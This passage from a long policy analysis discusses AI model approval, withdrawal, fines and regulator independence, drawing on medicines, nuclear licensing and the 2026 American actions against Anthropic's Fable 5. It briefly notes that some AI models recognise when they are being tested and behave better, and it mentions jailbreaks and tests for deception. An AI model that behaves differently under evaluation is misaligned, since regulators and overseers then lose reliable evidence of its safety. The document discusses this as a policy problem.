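In the last column, where the harm would be £10bn, releasing the model untested has an expected value of −£50m, so society would do better to ban the release. The test in the first row is still worth £24.65m compared with a ban. But a test that catches only half of the dangerous releases leaves society worse off than a ban would, by £5.2m in the second row and £15.1m in the fourth. A weak test is therefore a poor basis for approving the most dangerous models, even though it looks much better than no test.

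The regulator would also be wrong in more than nine in ten of its refusals. It would block 10.7% of all releases, made up of 0.8% that were dangerous and 9.9% that were safe. Developers would have good reason to complain, although the policy as a whole would still do more good than harm. Many of these mistakes would do less harm than the calculation assumes, because a developer can improve a blocked model, or supply better evidence, and apply again.

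### What approval has done in medicines

The best evidence on prior approval comes from medicines. In 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. The drug caused birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but only about 17 in the United States.

Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the requirement had more than halved the number of new drugs, with little improvement in their quality. Other economists pointed out that the number had also fallen in Britain, though by less, so the law was probably responsible for only part of the drop.

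A later change in the law allows a cleaner estimate of the harm from delay. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and a typical review shrank from more than two years to about one. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner, and lost at most 56,000 years to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. On these figures, the earlier delays had lost patients far more years of life than they saved. The estimates support giving a regulator enough staff to work quickly, but they provide little evidence about what would happen with no review at all.

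Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later, though the agency disputed their data. If they are right, a fixed deadline for AI reviews could lead officials to approve the hardest cases on the last day without enough scrutiny.

Nobody can directly measure how much harm approval prevents, because rejected drugs never reach the public. Thomas Hwang and colleagues found that 54% of 640 drugs in the last stage of trials failed, usually because they did not work well enough. Without an approval rule, companies might have sold some of these drugs without running the trials. Approval also misses many safety problems. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that 32% of the new drugs the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 were later withdrawn or received a new serious warning or other safety alert.

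### Whether licensing stopped nuclear power

Opponents of AI licensing often point to nuclear power. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only a handful in 1975, the year the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work. For decades, no company finished a reactor ordered after the commission's creation. The physicist Bernard Cohen blamed "regulatory ratcheting", in which officials kept changing the safety requirements for plants under construction, and estimated that it had quadrupled their cost.

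Orders also fell for reasons unrelated to the commission. After the oil crisis of 1973, electricity demand grew much more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates hurt any project that took ten years to build. France and South Korea also licensed their reactors, and they built dozens. In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues studied five decades of American reactor construction costs. They found that safety rules explained only part of the increase, and that labour productivity on recent projects was far below what the industry had expected.

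More recently, a licence has often not been enough to get a plant built. By 2018 the commission had approved 14 new reactors under a streamlined procedure. Companies have completed two, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, at a total cost of more than $30bn. They abandoned or shelved the others, mainly because of cost and cheap natural gas. Licensing probably made American nuclear power more expensive, but the claim that it alone stopped new plants does not fit this record. Cohen's complaint is the most useful part of the dispute for AI, because a regulator that changes its requirements halfway through a training run could waste a great deal of a developer's money. It should fix them before the run begins.

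### Why AI is harder to approve

Unlike a medicine, an AI model can change a great deal after approval, because its developer may update it every few weeks, connect it to new tools or let customers retrain it. If two-thirds of the danger in the worked example came from these later changes, which the test could not detect, the test would catch about 27% of dangerous releases instead of 80%, and the gain would fall from £10.65m to £0.25m.

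An AI regulator could approve plans for routine updates in advance, because reviewing every update would be too slow. The FDA does this for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can get approval for a plan that sets out future changes and how it will test them, and then make those changes without applying again. The AI regulator could require a new review when a model gains a new ability, such as acting on websites by itself.

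Tests are also less informative for AI than for medicines. A drug trial compares patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not, so it measures the outcome that matters. Testers of a frontier model look for dangerous abilities, and if they find none, they may not have tried the right method. Some models can recognise when they are being tested and behave better. Nobody knows what share of dangerous models any current test would catch, and the case for approval depends heavily on that share.

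Even thorough testing can leave questions about a model's safeguards unsettled, as Anthropic's Fable 5 shows. Before its release, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped spend thousands of hours trying to get around its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of dangerous request. After the release, somebody reported a narrower method. The company considered it trivial, but the government apparently forced the model off the market because of it.

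Approval matters most for open models, which anyone can download, because no authority can recall the copies. But Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the Trump administration left open models out of its framework for reviewing frontier models. The framework relies on developers' cooperation, and many of the best open models come from Chinese companies that have little reason to cooperate. The government therefore examines only the models it could still withdraw.

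### Withdrawal from the market and fines

The regulator normally withdraws a product after an investigation, either permanently or until the developer fixes it, to stop a known fault from causing more harm. It needs evidence that the model caused the problem and that a smaller remedy, such as a new filter, would not be enough. Withdrawal becomes harder with time because, once hospitals and banks have built software on a model, removing it may do more damage than the fault, as both the regulator and the developer know.

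At a press briefing on 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall AI models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in connection with particular incidents. This was only a warning, and the AI Office's publicly reported actions up to early December were limited to requests for information.

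A fine prevents violations only if companies expect to lose more by breaking a rule than they gain. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a developer with a turnover of £20bn, the maximum is £600m. If the company thought it had a one in five chance of paying that, the expected fine would be £120m, and it might still skip a safety test that would cost it £200m in lost sales.

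Mills reports that an American bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposes fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could therefore bring a fine of about $91m, which could ruin a small company but would hardly affect a very large one. Setting fines as a percentage of turnover is fairer and deters large companies better. But no fine can take more than the company has, so fines share the main weakness of liability when the possible harm is enormous.

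### The American interventions of June and July 2026

The United States moved from voluntary cooperation to something close to prior approval in about a month, without a new law. In May, President Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI about three hours before the ceremony. The draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, had called him with concerns that a voluntary review could turn into licensing.

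Trump signed a revised version on 2 June, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "other trusted partners", which may happen earlier than the public release. Under the order, these provisions cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order contained most of what a workable system needed except an obligation to take part. Just Security, a website on law and national security, published an argument that the courts would quickly stop any compulsory scheme that had no statute behind it.

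Ten days later, on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It relied on a statute that Congress had passed for another purpose. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of American export controls of its kind.

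Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identified the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often done this with sales of computer chips to China, but never as broadly as in this directive.

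Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood the problem to be a jailbreak that involved asking Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without one. Anthropic is an interested party, but the government has not published a different account. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on any formal test or agreed threshold. It added that the government's earlier quarrels with Anthropic made the motive hard to judge.

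On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to selected American users, and on 30 June lifted the remaining restrictions in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic meanwhile promised to let federal authorities examine its frontier models before release, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

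Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request and without waiting for an order. The administration cleared a general release on about 8 July, according to Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Conner argues that no single step amounted to licensing but that together they did, because every developer had now seen what might happen if it refused a request. The Center is a progressive think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion.

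The government completed its framework in early August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) pointed out that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to Britain's AI Security Institute.

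The term "licensing" describes the practical effect more accurately than it describes the law. A developer could still legally release a model without asking the government, but it would risk losing the model the following week. This gave the government much of the power of prior approval, while developers had no published standard to meet and no deadline they could rely on for an answer.

### What a statute would have changed

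A safety law would have changed the June order's target more than any other part of it. Export controls regulate who receives a product, so the government restricted the models by nationality, although an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. Under a safety law, a regulator could have ordered Anthropic to block the jailbreak, or to switch off the model's help with software flaws, while hundreds of millions of people kept using it for other things.

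A good statute would also have required written reasons and applied the same test to every developer. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, the regulator would have had to act against both companies or neither. Anthropic would also have had a better chance in court. The 2018 act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual rules for judicial review of American government agencies. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, but only with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a right for Congress to overrule the president. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

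A law requiring review before release might also have improved the timing. GPT-5.6 reached the public about 12 days late, which was a nuisance for OpenAI and its customers. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days after people had begun to rely on it, which was much more disruptive. Such a law would have made delays before release more common and interruptions after release rarer. It would not have eliminated interruptions after release, because someone may discover a new jailbreak at any time.

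Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Even under such a law, someone would have had to decide whether one narrow jailbreak made a model too dangerous to sell, and in June there was no accepted way to measure that. Anthropic has since said it will work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A regulator could adopt that scale, but it would be judging the companies by a measure they wrote themselves.

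## Independence from government and from AI companies

A regulator is independent if neither the government nor the companies it oversees can decide its cases. Independence matters more as a regulator gains power over which models people may use, because governments and companies then have more to gain from influencing it.

Suppose two invented American developers, Alder and Birch, submit new models to an AI regulator in the same month. Alder's model passes every test, but the president wants it blocked because a political rival runs the company. Birch's model fails a test of whether it helps with cyberattacks, but Birch provides a third of the regulator's budget and wants the model approved. An independent regulator would approve Alder's model and refuse Birch's.

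### The parts of independence

Independence has four parts, and a regulator can have some without the others. One is who appoints the leaders, how long they serve, and on what grounds they can be dismissed. Members of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, serve for seven years, and until 2026 the law let the president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A fixed term protects leaders less if they need the president's goodwill to be reappointed.

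A secure budget matters because a government can otherwise stop a regulator from acting by underfunding it, without having to overrule it. Freedom from instruction means that nobody outside the regulator can tell it how to decide a case. EU law, for example, requires data protection authorities to "neither seek nor take instructions from anybody". Independence from AI companies depends on rules about shareholdings, gifts, board seats, fees and future jobs.

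The EU's AI Office has strong powers over developers but little institutional separation from its parent, the European Commission. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, so it could be tempted to treat an American developer leniently during a trade dispute.

### Independence in law and in practice

Legal protection does not always keep a regulator independent. In January 2025, British ministers who wanted regulators to do more for economic growth pushed out Marcus Bokkerink, the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, without changing the authority's legal status. They made Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, interim chair. In 2012, Hungary ended its data protection commissioner's term early by abolishing his office. The EU's highest court ruled two years later that this broke EU law.

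In 2007, Martino Maggetti surveyed 16 regulators in western Europe to see how closely their independence in practice matched their independence in law. He found that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. A regulator's age, its ties to regulators in other countries, and the number of political actors able to block a change in the law also mattered. His sample was small, and in a larger one in 2013, Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop found that regulators with stronger legal protection did tend to be more independent in practice.

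Central banks provide a longer record. In a 1992 study, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared central banks in 72 countries. In rich countries, inflation was lower where the law gave the central bank more independence. In developing countries, the law made no visible difference, but inflation was higher where central bank governors lost their jobs more often. Argentina's governors had legal terms of four years, but they customarily offered to resign when the government changed, and they lasted about a year on average.

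An AI regulator would start without the age or the ties to foreign counterparts that helped the regulators Maggetti studied act independently. Legal protection would probably help, but a parliament should not expect the statute alone to make the regulator independent.

### Reasons for and against insulation from government

Elections are one reason to keep ministers out of the regulator's decisions on individual cases. A minister who has just announced a developer's new data centre in a marginal constituency will not want the regulator to block that developer's model a month before the vote. The harm from a bad approval may not appear until after the minister has left office.

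A more serious danger is that a government will use regulation to retaliate against a company. When the American government forced Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, its earlier disputes with the company made its motive hard to judge. An independent regulator might have made the same decision, but fewer people would have suspected retaliation.

Governments also use AI. The British tax authority ran faulty checks on child benefit, and government bodies operate much of the live facial recognition in use. A regulator that takes orders from ministers would have to investigate its own superiors.

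The main argument against insulating the regulator from government is that voters cannot dismiss a commissioner. Officials chosen by one government could prevent the next from keeping an election promise to slow AI down or speed it up.

National security is another reason for government involvement. Intelligence agencies may know that a foreign state is already exploiting a model's weakness but be unable to tell all of a regulator's staff. Armed forces may depend on a model that the regulator wants to withdraw.

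Both arguments are stronger for general policy than for individual cases. Ministers can decide how much risk the country accepts and publish the rule, and the regulator can then apply it to Alder and Birch alike. For national security, the law can let ministers give the regulator written directions. British ministers already have a similar power over Ofcom. If the law requires each direction to be published, or at least disclosed to a parliamentary committee, ministers will find it harder to use security as an excuse to punish a rival.

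### The Supreme Court's ruling on removal

In March 2025, President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the FTC, which enforces competition and consumer law. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

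The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to a single president. The majority reasoned that anyone who uses that power must answer to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss them at will. It argued that this lets voters know whom to blame, and that an agency insulated from the president is still subject to politics because it often becomes more dependent on Congress. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners and allowed Congress to set up many other agencies in the same way.

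The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* classed three FTC powers as executive: writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies in its own proceedings, and suing in federal court. An AI regulator would need at least some of these to fine a developer or block a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress can probably no longer protect the members of any commission that exercises executive power from being fired without cause. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the dissenting justices warned that the president could now dismiss the heads of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which supporters of an AI regulator often take as a model.

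The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, is the clearest exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four, the Court refused to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, while her case continued. The law firm Jones Day (2026) traces the exception to a historical tradition of independent monetary policy. The majority in *Slaughter* linked that tradition to the First and Second Banks of the United States, the first founded in 1791. An AI regulator would have no comparable history.

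Another exception may be more useful. The majority accepted that some bodies created by Congress have no executive power, and it distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Congress might therefore be able to protect the leaders of an institute that tests models and publishes the results but cannot give orders. It could tell the public that Alder's model had passed and Birch's had failed, but it could not stop the release of either.

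The Court also did not decide whether Congress can protect judges of specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court, from dismissal. Nor did it decide whether the president can directly dismiss officials appointed by an agency's head, which matters for an AI regulator because its senior testers might be appointed that way.

Congress could still write removal protection into an AI law and hope that the courts accept it. But when the Court finds such protection unlawful, it usually strikes it out and leaves the rest of the law in force. The president could then control a commission with all the power Congress intended for an independent body. Congress would do better to decide how much power to give the regulator on the assumption that the president can dismiss its leaders.

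### What Congress can still do

The Congressional Research Service lists several remaining options. The Senate can refuse to confirm the president's nominees. Congress can set procedures that an agency must follow before it acts, and can require a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or more than a simple majority of votes.

Suppose an AI commission has five members, at most three of them from the president's party, and needs four members present and four votes to block a model. If the courts accept the party limit, the president's three allies cannot block a model without a vote from one of the other two members. If the president fires those two, the commission loses its quorum and cannot block anything.

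But then the commission cannot block Birch's model either. If the law lets developers release a model unless the commission objects, Birch can release a model that failed a safety test. If the law requires prior approval, neither company can release anything, so the president gets what he wanted from Alder by shutting down the whole system. A similar shutdown happened at the National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and workers. It could not decide cases for most of 2025 because Trump had fired a member and left it without a quorum.

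Protected funding has limits too, because it shields a regulator from a hostile Congress but does little against a hostile agency head. *A Federal AI Authority*, a plan by Poulos, a candidate for Congress in Massachusetts, would rely on dedicated taxes, staggered terms, binding standards for decisions and parallel state regulators if the courts ruled out removal protection. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau already gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of from annual votes in Congress. In 2025, however, an acting director chosen by Trump declined to request the next payment and tried to dismiss most of the staff.

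State regulators are the strongest part of Poulos's plan, because the president cannot fire them. California could examine Alder's model and publish a different result. That might embarrass the president, but it would not put a federally banned model back on sale.

### Sunstein's commission

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, proposed a new agency in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), ten weeks after the ruling. He called the paper's sixteen short notes "preliminary, incomplete, and tentative". He wanted five members, including a chair, because a group deliberates more than a single head and brings in more points of view. He favoured independence in principle, to reduce political pressure, but thought Congress could probably no longer provide it.

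The commission would investigate, require regular reports from AI companies and impose fines. It would make rules under the ordinary procedures of American administrative law, generally after weighing costs and benefits. It could also issue emergency orders against "imminent or catastrophic threats". It might have to report on the dangers of AI within 90 days of its creation, perhaps in public and classified versions, and consult the secretaries of defence and state in certain cases. Sunstein was unsure whether it should license models and whether AI companies should fund it.

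Instead of legal protection, he proposes that the president publicly promise to dismiss members only for good cause. He accepts that no court could enforce the promise but thinks it could still be important. It would make firing a commissioner who refused to block Alder's model more politically damaging. But a president willing to use the commission against a rival is also more likely than most to break the promise, so Alder could rely on it least under such a president.

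The emergency power is the most likely route for abuse, because it lets the commission act before anyone has tested its reasons. Sunstein would "probably" allow courts to review emergency orders. The design needs that review and a short time limit on each order. Birch would have less influence than the president. If the law required AI companies to fund the commission, Birch could not threaten to stop paying.

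### Regulatory capture and the movement of staff

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it to their own benefit, for example to keep competitors out. Capture can happen without bribery, because officials may depend on companies for information, come to share their outlook, or hope to work for them later.

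Companies can also influence a regulator through politicians. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that objections from some technology executives helped stop Trump from signing the order in May. If the president can instruct the AI regulator, a company needs to persuade only the president. Making the regulator independent of government therefore also partly protects it from companies.

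Many regulators later work for the industries they oversaw. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad followed 55 reviewers of cancer and blood drugs at the US Food and Drug Administration. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for drug companies. These figures do not show that the reviewers had been lenient.

In 2018, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to companies that later hired them. The effect was strongest in years when those companies were hiring. The patents also appeared to be of lower quality.

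By contrast, Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had generally pursued their cases more aggressively if they later joined private law firms, perhaps to show off their skill. The study followed 336 lawyers across 284 accounting cases, and there were some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

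Approving AI models looks more like examining patents than deciding court cases. An official decides on an application from a company that might soon offer her a job, and few outsiders can tell whether she decided well. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, she may also have few other places to use her skills. It would help to bar staff from joining a developer for a year or two after they handle its models, and to give each decision to several reviewers.

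Rules about staff who used to work for AI companies are harder to get right. The Trump administration replaced Collin Burns, its first choice to lead the government's AI testing centre, because he had once worked for Anthropic, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). A ban on former employees would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models. A president could also enforce the ban selectively, removing Alder's former staff from the regulator while keeping Birch's.

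### Who pays for the regulator

Taxes, compulsory levies and voluntary contributions expose a regulator to different people.

| Source of money | What the president could do | What Birch could do |
|---|---|---|
| General taxes | Propose cuts if the regulator approves Alder's model | Lobby politicians for cuts |
| Compulsory levy | Try to have the levy lowered | Lobby for a lower levy, but not refuse to pay |
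| Voluntary contributions | Put pressure on the donors | Stop paying |

If the regulator has a budget of $300m, Birch's third is $100m. With voluntary funding, Birch could withdraw that money after a decision it disliked, and the regulator might have to dismiss a third of its staff. Birch would not need to threaten to do this, because everyone at the regulator would know it was possible.

A levy solves this only if a company cannot choose a friendlier regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some American lenders could choose their federal supervisor by changing their type of charter, and their fees funded the supervisors. One large lender, Washington Mutual, provided 12% to 15% of the budget of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which repeatedly found faults at the bank but did little about them. The bank collapsed in September 2008, and Congress later abolished the office. If AI developers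 could choose between two approved testing bodies, those bodies could compete for fees in the same way.

Levies can also give an industry influence over how a regulator works. Every five years, American drug companies negotiate with the Food and Drug Administration over their fees and the agency's review deadlines, which affect how long reviewers have to look for problems.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives unusually direct evidence about who should pay for inspections. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half of 473 plants, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the legal limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers made several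 changes together, so the common fund may explain only part of the result.

The best way to fund testing seems to be a levy set by law, which developers pay into a common fund, with each developer's share set by a fixed formula. The part of the regulator that writes the rules could rely on general taxation, because it needs less money and companies have more to gain from influencing it.

### How FINRA works

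The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit organisation, funded by its members' fees, that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It writes and enforces rules, licenses brokers, monitors markets for manipulation and insider trading, and settles disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Membership is compulsory for most firms that deal with the public, although people call FINRA a self-regulatory organisation.

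The SEC supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules before they take effect. A broker punished by FINRA can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The industry pays for FINRA's detailed supervision, and the government doesn't have to hire all the inspectors itself.

Critics say that the industry also gets lenient treatment. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, complained that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to obey the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but SLCG Economic Consulting found that it labelled none in the first year, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG has an interest in the subject because it advises law firms that bring and defend securities cases, but the complete absence of labels is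 still hard to dismiss.

FINRA also has thousands of members, so it can anger almost any one of them without risking much of its funding. An AI version would lack this advantage. If its members were five frontier developers, it would get a fifth of its money from each on average, and probably more from the largest.

### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a standards body with federal oversight and a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would have to compete for skilled staff and pay for large amounts of computing power.

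The body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The tests would look for dangerous abilities in biology and cyberattacks, attempts to get around safety controls, and signs of deception. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret.

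The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) highlighted this part of the plan. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law, so a slowdown would need government support or a new statute.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the proposal, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic broadly agreed on outside testing before release and a single American system. This agreement makes the plan easier to carry out, but when the companies under supervision all like a regulator's design, outsiders should check what it would require of those companies.

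According to Kahn, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said the plan needed a precise route from voluntary to compulsory testing and independent audits of compliance.

 

In *Financial Crises Teach Us*, Graham Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but argues from the history of finance that they cannot replace public oversight.

In the voluntary phase, the body could not block Alder's model, so a president who wanted to block it would have to use other powers. Once the tests became compulsory, he could also act through the federal agency that oversaw the body. An American appeals court ruled in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC reviewed the decision, because a private organisation needs government supervision to use that much power. A private AI body would probably need a similar reviewer, whom the president could probably dismiss after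 *Slaughter*.

Birch would have strong influence from the start, because it would help fund the body and design the first tests, and it might have allies on the board. Hassabis's plan for secret, independently written tests would reduce that influence, but only "eventually".

### The White House plan

Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering something similar (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, Claims Journal, 2026). According to the report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent body that would report to the SEC. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, and Trump had not yet seen it. Bloomberg could not establish who would pay for the body, what its tests would cover or how closely the SEC would supervise AI companies.

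The plan had to be acceptable to an administration that disliked licensing. Earlier in July, the outgoing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan had ruled out any formal licensing requirement, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", in a post quoted in The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). Officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but the work has since stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

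Based on the published details, this plan would protect Alder least. A president can create a body quickly by executive order, but that president or the next can change or cancel it just as quickly. Birch's influence would depend on the funding, which the officials had not settled.

### Five unresolved questions

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, two of whom previously advised American government agencies on AI, thought that a body like FINRA could work but that its design would decide whether anyone trusted it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, raised five unresolved questions:

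- **Independence.** Companies that pay their own examiners create a conflict of interest, as happened when issuers of bonds paid the agencies that rated them before 2008. FINRA gives public members a majority on its board, but those members can acquire conflicts of their own over time.
- **National security.** The body would discover dangerous capabilities and hold access to every leading developer's unreleased models, so foreign spies would target it.
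- **Legitimacy.** Allied governments may not accept an American body funded by American companies. The public may not trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.
- **Access and talent.** A body that sees only what developers choose to show it cannot be independent in any useful sense, and most of the people able to test frontier models work for companies.
- **Measurement.** Nobody has a settled method for judging how dangerous a model is, and a certificate can become out of date when the model changes.

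Their main remedy is to separate three jobs. One organisation would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, without any money from AI companies. Companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of public service would carry out the tests, such as RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaigns for civil rights online. Companies would promise money and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

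This design works best against Birch. Birch's money would pay for tools that every tester uses, but Birch could not change the pass mark or the result. The weak point is the "neutral" money for writing the standards, which has no stated source. If it came from the government, the president could threaten to cut it. RAND also gets much of its income from the federal government, and the Center for Democracy & Technology accepts donations from technology companies, so neither is completely free of the pressures in this case.

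Alder would benefit from having testers whom the president could not fire. If they published a clean result, the president would find it harder to justify a ban, though he could still claim that a secret finding outweighed it. Nguyen and colleagues partly anticipate this by asking for rules, fixed before the first secret finding, on which results are public, which go only to the developer and which are classified. But their plan does not specify who would have the legal power to block a model, which is the power the president wants to use.

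### Gadinis's case for standards and auditors

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) concluded from the *Slaughter* ruling that the United States should not create an AI agency. He pointed out that the rival plans from Senator Bernie Sanders, the Senate majority leader John Thune and the Treasury all give final authority to a federal official whom the president can fire. He described the Treasury's version as reporting to a Treasury official, whereas Bloomberg had named the SEC, but the president would be in charge either way.

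Gadinis argues that companies have already built much of what a regulator would require. Microsoft has handled more than 1,900 cases in its internal review of sensitive uses since 2019, and the review once led it to refuse to supply real-time face recognition for police body cameras. METR, an independent evaluator, spent a month in the spring of 2026 with unreleased models at four laboratories. In his view, there is still no written standard that developers must meet, and there are no independent auditors to check that they have met it.

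His model is accounting, where professional bodies set up a committee in London in 1973 to write international standards. The committee worked like a club for 25 years, then changed after the SEC refused to recognise its standards. From 2001, the members of a new board worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009, a group of securities regulators gained a veto over who sits on the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

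The history of accounting also shows the limits of this approach. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, the international board hurriedly relaxed a rule on how banks value their assets, after heavy pressure from European governments. Its members had every formal protection that Gadinis describes except the monitoring group, which was created later. Auditors also needed more supervision. After Arthur Andersen approved the misleading accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, Congress created a public board to inspect auditors and placed it under the SEC. The accounting system that Gadinis admires therefore relies on a federal agency to make companies follow the standards and to supervise their auditors.

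Under his plan, the president could not order an auditor to fail Alder's model and could not gain control of the standard by firing one official. Birch would be harder to restrain. If it chose and paid its own auditor, it would be in the same position as the Gujarat plants before the experiment. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund would solve much of that problem. But an auditor can only report that Birch's model failed, and someone with legal authority would still have to keep it off the market.

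Alder would not be safe either, because none of these designs takes away the export-control powers that the government used against Anthropic in June. A president who could not influence the auditors could use those powers instead. Congress could prevent this by making the AI law the only legal basis for withdrawing a model on safety grounds, with a narrow exception for national security.

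## How a regulator builds technical expertise

An independent regulator with all the powers it needs can still approve a dangerous model if nobody on its staff can tell that the model is dangerous. A parliament can create a power to test models with one clause of an act, but the people who can do the testing take years to train and can resign at short notice.

### Four kinds of expertise

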